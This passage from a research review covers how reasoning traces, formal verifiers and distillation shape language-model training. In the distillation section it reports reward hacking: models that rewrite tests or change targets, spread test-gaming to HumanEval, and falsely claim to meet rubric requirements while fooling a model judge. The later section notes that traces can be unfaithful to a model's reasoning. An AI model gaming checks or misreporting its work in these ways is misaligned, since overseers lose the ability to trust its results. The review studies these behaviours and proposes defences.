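Giving the model a formal version of each problem added 9.3 points, more than all the later steps combined. The separate rewards, which are the only part of training that uses Lean's verdicts, added one point, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions, which could be chance. The 0.8-point gap between real and random rewards could also be chance, which suggests that this model had little left to learn from these problems. The repairs added 2.9 points, but they use Lean while the model is answering, so they don't show how well Lean works as a reward.

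Even the one point isn't all due to Lean, because the separate rewards also use the answer key to grade each case. Chen and colleagues did not run a version without the Lean component. When they applied each case's reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to 90.8%, below plain GRPO, and when they swapped the rewards for "true" and "false", it fell to 72.8%. A correct verdict on one part of a trace can therefore lower accuracy if training applies it to the whole trace.

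LogicReward, an earlier method that uses a theorem prover to help reward reasoning steps, scored 94.7% on the same test, higher than VeriLogic without repairs. But the comparison used LogicReward's published weights, so its training may have differed in other ways.

The choice of problems favors all of these methods. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if its translation passed Lean's checks and, when the answer was true or false, they had found a proof. The test therefore leaves out the questions on which a formal signal would most likely fail. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, VeriLogic's lead over the best competing method shrank to 0.3 to 0.8 points, so most of the benefit depends on writing out the three cases.

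### Four comparisons side by side

| Study | Without the formal check | With the formal check | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poesia and colleagues, LogicGuide | 80% (all right answers) | 86% (certified answers) | The number of traces kept |
| Chen and colleagues, JURY-RL on Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% (majority vote) | 43.2% (proof gate alone), 43.9% (with fallback) | Three outside models, and the fallback rule |
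| Chen and colleagues, PRoSFI on hard problems | 91.3% right, 22.0% right and sound | 93.0% right, 76.1% right and sound | The output format, and perhaps the formal premises |
| Chen and colleagues, VeriLogic on Qwen3-8B | 92.7% | 93.7% (before repairs) | Extra feedback from the answer key |

The formal check did better in every comparison, but usually by only one or two points of accuracy. Its advantage was largest on LogicGuide's puzzles, where guessing was easy and the model was weak enough to need to guess. The formal check may improve the soundness of the reasoning much more. Only PRoSFI measured this, and it found an effect so large that the grader's mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it.

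LogicGuide, PRoSFI and VeriLogic all used an answer key alongside the formal check, so they show what the check adds to an answer key. Only JURY-RL tests whether a formal check can replace the answer key. All four studies used fairly small models on short problems, and the people who designed each method also ran its study.

No study has yet isolated the effect of the verdict. Such a study would keep the prompts, translations, outside models and fallback rule fixed and change only whether the verdict came from Lean, a language model reading the same formal text, or a coin toss. Poesia and colleagues came closest by changing only the filter, but they tested just one small model. VeriLogic's random-reward run replaced only the answer reward and kept the proof reward.

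Such an experiment would also need several training runs per reward, because JURY-RL's two apparently identical runs ended up far apart. It should also give each method the same amount of computation. In the time JURY-RL spent checking proofs for one step, a run with an answer key could have completed two more steps. ReClor scores only the chosen option, so it remains unknown whether training on certified puzzles makes a model's arguments in ordinary language sounder.

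## What follows for training on reasoning traces?

Fine-tuning on correct traces and reinforcement learning can both rely on the same answer key, but a model learns different things from them.

### Copying traces or rewarding outcomes

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) make the main theoretical argument for rewards in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They score a response for both accuracy and speed. A response with a budget of *H* tokens gets no points until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for each token left in the budget. If *H* is 1,000, a solution at token 300 scores about 700 points.

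A *verifier-free* method gets *n* correct traces from an expert and copies them without seeing their scores. A *verifier-based* method gets *n* of the base model's own responses, right and wrong, with their scores. The simple version that Setlur and colleagues analyze trains a grader on those scores and then optimizes the policy against it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two methods fall short of a good policy by

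$$\text{copying, in the worst case: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{using a verifier: at most } \frac{1}{c_0}\cdot\frac{H}{n}$$

With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, copying can lose 100 points, while the verifier-based method loses at most 1/*c*₀ points. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the token budget *H*, the loss from copying grows with √*H*, while the loss from the verifier-based method stays constant.

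The result depends on two properties of the base model. First, its correct solutions to the same problem must vary a lot in token count, which the paper calls *heterogeneity*. Many different experts could have produced such varied traces, so a model trained only to copy them needs a lot of data to learn which behavior is best. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance, *c*₀, of producing a response that scores well above its own average on the problem. This property, *anti-concentration*, means training can use the reward to find better responses.

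On MATH, Setlur and colleagues estimated that *c*₀ was about a quarter of the base model's accuracy. Ignoring constants, the verifier-based bound is smaller only if *c*₀ exceeds 1/√*n*. With *n* = 10,000 examples, the base model's accuracy would have to exceed about 4%, so the theorem guarantees little on problems that the model almost never solves.

STaR counts as verifier-free here, even though it uses an answer key to select traces. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues sampled from the base model until a trace was correct, then fine-tuned on it. This filters out wrong answers, but the model still copies a correct trace of 2,000 tokens as readily as one of 200. As shown earlier, STaR approximates a policy gradient, but for a reward that ignores length. The theorem therefore compares copying successful traces with learning from scores, not feedback from the model itself with feedback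 from an outside check.

Their largest experiments test the theorem only indirectly. On MATH, they compared fine-tuning Llama models on traces that joined several wrong attempts to a correct one with sampling many short solutions and letting a trained grader pick the best. The grader method used tokens about eight times more efficiently at test time and training data six times more efficiently. But it involved no reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence for choosing among answers than for training on rewards. Fine-tuning did better on problems whose correct solutions varied little.

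### What later tests found

Reinforcement learning sometimes adds little to imitating demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks about diagnosing failures in GPU and model training. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, 60 steps of GRPO added 0.22 points on familiar tasks (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, which left GRPO little to compare. This roughly matches the theorem's prediction for cases where anti-concentration fails, though 60 steps is a short run.

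Copying demonstrations did serious damage in another test. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on counterexamples to false theorems, and the share of true theorems that the model recognized as true fell from 27% to zero in every run. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome then raised the share to 65%. The demonstrations apparently taught the model to produce a counterexample whatever the question. Including some true theorems might have prevented this with less effort.

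*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on the anti-concentration bound to study how many samples reinforcement learning needs. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a proof by Joshi and colleagues that the standard fine-tuning objective can fail to maximize a verifier's score even when every demonstration is correct. Joshi and colleagues respond by learning the verifier. *Entropy Regularization* instead keeps the demonstrations and adds an entropy term to the objective, which substantially improved accuracy with almost no added overhead. Some of the disadvantage of copying traces may therefore come from the objective rather than the traces.

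### Does a trace have to be correct to teach?

Two studies trained small models from scratch on tasks where a program can check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes, with traces that list the squares a standard search algorithm examined. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic word problems that need a known number of operations. Both also trained models on *swapped* traces, where each problem keeps its correct final answer but is given the trace from a different problem.

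| Traces used in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may have loops | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations (harder than training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Correct, first 10% of sentences scrambled | – | – | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
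| Correct, first 30% of sentences scrambled | – | – | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than none. In the word problems, irrelevant traces were worse than no trace on average and did not help on the hard questions. But scrambling the start of a correct trace did little harm, even though none of the scrambled traces passed the checker. They may still work because they contain the problem's own intermediate values. In the mazes, the model may benefit mainly from the extra computation of writing more tokens. Neither study tests these explanations directly.

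Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share, but returned to its original level or higher when they swapped nearly all of them. They conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

Larger pretrained models also tolerate a lot of error. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 4,618 long traces from another model, QwQ, and altered the traces in several ways:

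| Training traces | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| An equal number with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all steps deleted except the final solution | 49.5% |

Training on correct traces added 9.6 points. Training on traces with wrong answers lost a third of that gain, and randomizing 70% of the digits lost nearly half. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does.

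Digit frequencies explain the collapse at 100%. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), compared with 7% for each wrong digit. A model that learned these frequencies would still favor the right digit. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the frequencies no longer indicate which one is right.

Two other papers suggest that developers should keep some traces with wrong answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on such traces from a stronger model could work better than training on correct human-written ones, perhaps because model-written text is closer to what the student model would write. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% when trained on only the 421 with correct answers. The gap is only two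 questions, and the full set was more than twice as large. Filtering for correct answers also removed many long traces on difficult problems, which changed the mix of questions in the training data.

### When later training repairs the damage

A correct outcome reward can make up for bad traces. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, took human-written GSM8K solutions, inserted an error such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and usually carried it through to the answer. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 361 versions of the data and then applied GRPO with the correct answer key. The figures are the share of test questions with at least one right answer in two attempts:

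| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight short traces with false sums | – | 69.3% |

The false sums were just lines such as "655 + 115 = 26" in the right layout. Misra and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches the *form* of a response and that reinforcement learning then finds the reasoning, or *function*. The comparison with no fine-tuning strongly supports the first claim. But eight short traces with *true* sums led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why false sums would teach more than true ones. The runs probably vary by several points, so the advantage of short traces over full solutions is uncertain.

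Accuracy after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning could therefore choose the wrong traces by judging them on the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

### Why filtering still helps in self-training

Filtering for sound steps has improved results in other studies. In the LogicGuide comparison described earlier, certified traces gave better results, and *K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026) found a similar benefit without a formal checker. Li and Zhang ran two self-training methods, RFT and ReST-EM, on Mistral and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a process reward model to the usual answer check raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 1.9 to 3.6 points.

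Li and Zhang's own method averages 70.4% on Mistral, compared with 67.1% for ReST-EM with the process reward model. It has the model list the facts it will use and mark where each one enters the reasoning. Among traces with the right answer, it favors those whose facts appear in a common order. The listing and marking also change how the model writes its traces, so the extra gain is not due to filtering alone.

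The difference may depend on what the model still has to learn from the traces. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model learned a new style from a stronger reasoning model, writing long attempts in which it backtracks and checks its work. A trace with a wrong answer still demonstrates that style. In self-training, the traces are already in the model's own style. Fine-tuning mainly makes the arguments in them more likely, so flawed arguments do more harm.

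The kind of error also matters. Errors from random digits partly cancel out, but a model's own mistakes tend to recur, and training on them reinforces them. Subsequent reinforcement learning with a good verifier can correct much of this, whereas plain self-training has no such later stage. These explanations fit most of the results, but no experiment has varied the author of the traces while keeping the errors and questions the same.

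### What distillation passes on

*Distillation* trains a model on another model's outputs. The clearest evidence that it can pass on reward exploitation is the *Countdown-Code* experiment described earlier (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model gets some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression in one file that passes a test in another. It can edit both files, so it can also pass by rewriting the test or changing the target.

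The traces came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues applied the usual filter, keeping every trace that passed the test. Successful cheating also passes, so about 190 of the 15,599 remaining traces (1.2%) contained it. After fine-tuning, all six student models had exploitation rates near zero. During reinforcement learning, the rate peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

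A model that rarely cheats after training on a small share of traces that contain cheating may cheat often when the share is larger. Llama-3.2-3B exploited the test less than 20% of the time after training on the original traces. A separate experiment trained it on 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Its exploitation rate reached about 80% at all three shares, and did so sooner at higher ones.

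Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from the traces it trained on. It almost always overwrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered exploitation without the traces, changed the target number. But the 7-billion-parameter model's habit also spread to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it began to write programs that just returned the answers to the visible tests. A model judge flagged 38% of its passing solutions, up from 3% before any of this training.

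Removing the cheating traces before fine-tuning worked better than any remedy during reinforcement learning. The model then solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the highest rate of any condition. Instructions not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating, but the model also solved far fewer problems honestly.

Graders that follow a written marking scheme, or rubric, have a similar problem. *OPD Before RL* (2026) fine-tuned a model on teacher responses written to satisfy such a rubric, then rewarded it with a model judge. The student increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without doing so. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for such claims. Instructing the judge to ignore them lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.404.

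The alternative was *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher guides it token by token. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading barely changed the score. Copying finished responses may have taught the student the wording of compliance, though the exact cause is unclear.

Honest demonstrations can also counteract exploitation during training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the Countdown-Code task with demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. It combined the test reward with a second reward from a classifier that learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's output. Once cheating becomes common in that output, the classifier can use it to identify the model's responses, so the reward for cheating falls. The trained model nearly matched one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated.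 This method depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

### Can a trained trace be read as an account?

People also read traces to find out why a model gave an answer. A trace needs to be both faithful and valid for that purpose, and being useful in training does not guarantee that it is either.

Rationalized traces start at a disadvantage because the model wrote them to fit an answer it already had. After training on them, the model may rely on such text when answering, but nothing in the procedure selects for that.

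Knowing the correct answer does not seem to improve a model's reasoning steps much. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models with and without the answer in the prompt. Having the answer made the models significantly better at finding errors in given solutions in only one of 12 comparisons, and that gain was tiny. It consistently improved the models' own traces on only one of the four datasets, a set of commonsense questions.

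*Position* (2025), an essay against treating traces as thoughts, points out that an outcome reward does not constrain the steps. In the mazes that may have loops, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the mazes without loops, that share stayed around 98%.

In the theorem by Wen and colleagues, outcome rewards favor sound reasoning when it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. The swapped-trace results don't contradict this. They show that invalid traces can work just as well as valid ones in mazes, and in that case the reward gives valid traces no advantage.

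Validity can also fall when training uses no reward. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model by imitation on valid traces only. On problems with 15 operations, the hardest in training, 0.5% of right answers had an invalid trace. With 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of those invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors and failed only because they used the wrong quantities from the problem, so a reader would have to work through the dependencies to notice the mistake. Some of the right answers were probably luck, since always answering zero scores about 15%.

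The same study shows how a trace can suggest planning that did not happen. The model's solutions normally contained only the quantities needed for the answer. But when the researchers kept the problem text and asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued working towards the answer to the original question. On problems with 20 operations, this change raised the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts.

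These experiments measure validity, not faithfulness. Yu and colleagues' test of cutting rationales short, described at the start, came closer to measuring faithfulness.

Training a model's internal representations against a verifier does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) added a small classifier that predicts the verifier's verdict from the model's activations as it processes the rationale, and trained the model to make this prediction accurate. In a test with Lean proofs, the classifier's accuracy rose from near chance to 100%. On a synthetic task, replacing the activations changed the model's later claim in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without this training, so the information influenced the output.

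In a test on explaining code, however, the classifier reached 98.6% while the written explanations described unrelated algorithms, even though the short structured claims in the same responses were correct. The models were small and were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the failure may be less common in stronger ones. But it shows that correct information inside a model may not appear in what the model writes, even when training deliberately put it there.

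### What to record and what to filter

Most of these problems are easier to find if the developer keeps more than the text of the successful traces:

| Record | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the trace, and whether its prompt included the answer or the grading rubric | Separates rationalized or rubric-guided text from unaided attempts |
| The verifier's version and its verdict | Allows rechecking if the verifier turns out to be faulty |
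| How often the model solves each question | Shows whether a filter is removing the hard questions |
| Failed attempts | Provides training data for a grader and shows which mistakes recur |
| A stricter check on a random sample | Estimates how many accepted traces are wrong or unsound |

Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by their origin, direction and structure. The results of the stricter check are more useful if they include these details, because a 2% rate of scattered arithmetic slips is much less worrying than a 1% rate of traces in which the model edits the tests.

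Filtering should first remove traces that exploit the reward, and it has to check something that the reward misses. In Countdown-Code, comparing the files before and after each attempt would catch every exploit. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend making the test files read-only. Filtering out unsound steps is most worthwhile when the model trains on its own traces, or when people will rely on the reasoning. For traces from a stronger model, a strict answer filter may do more harm by removing hard questions than good by removing wrong answers. A fair test would compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size and difficulty, after any reinforcement learning that will follow.

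Reading traces by hand also helps, but small samples miss rare problems. If 1.2% of traces contain an exploit, 100 randomly chosen traces have a 30% chance of including none. With 250 traces, the chance falls to 5%.
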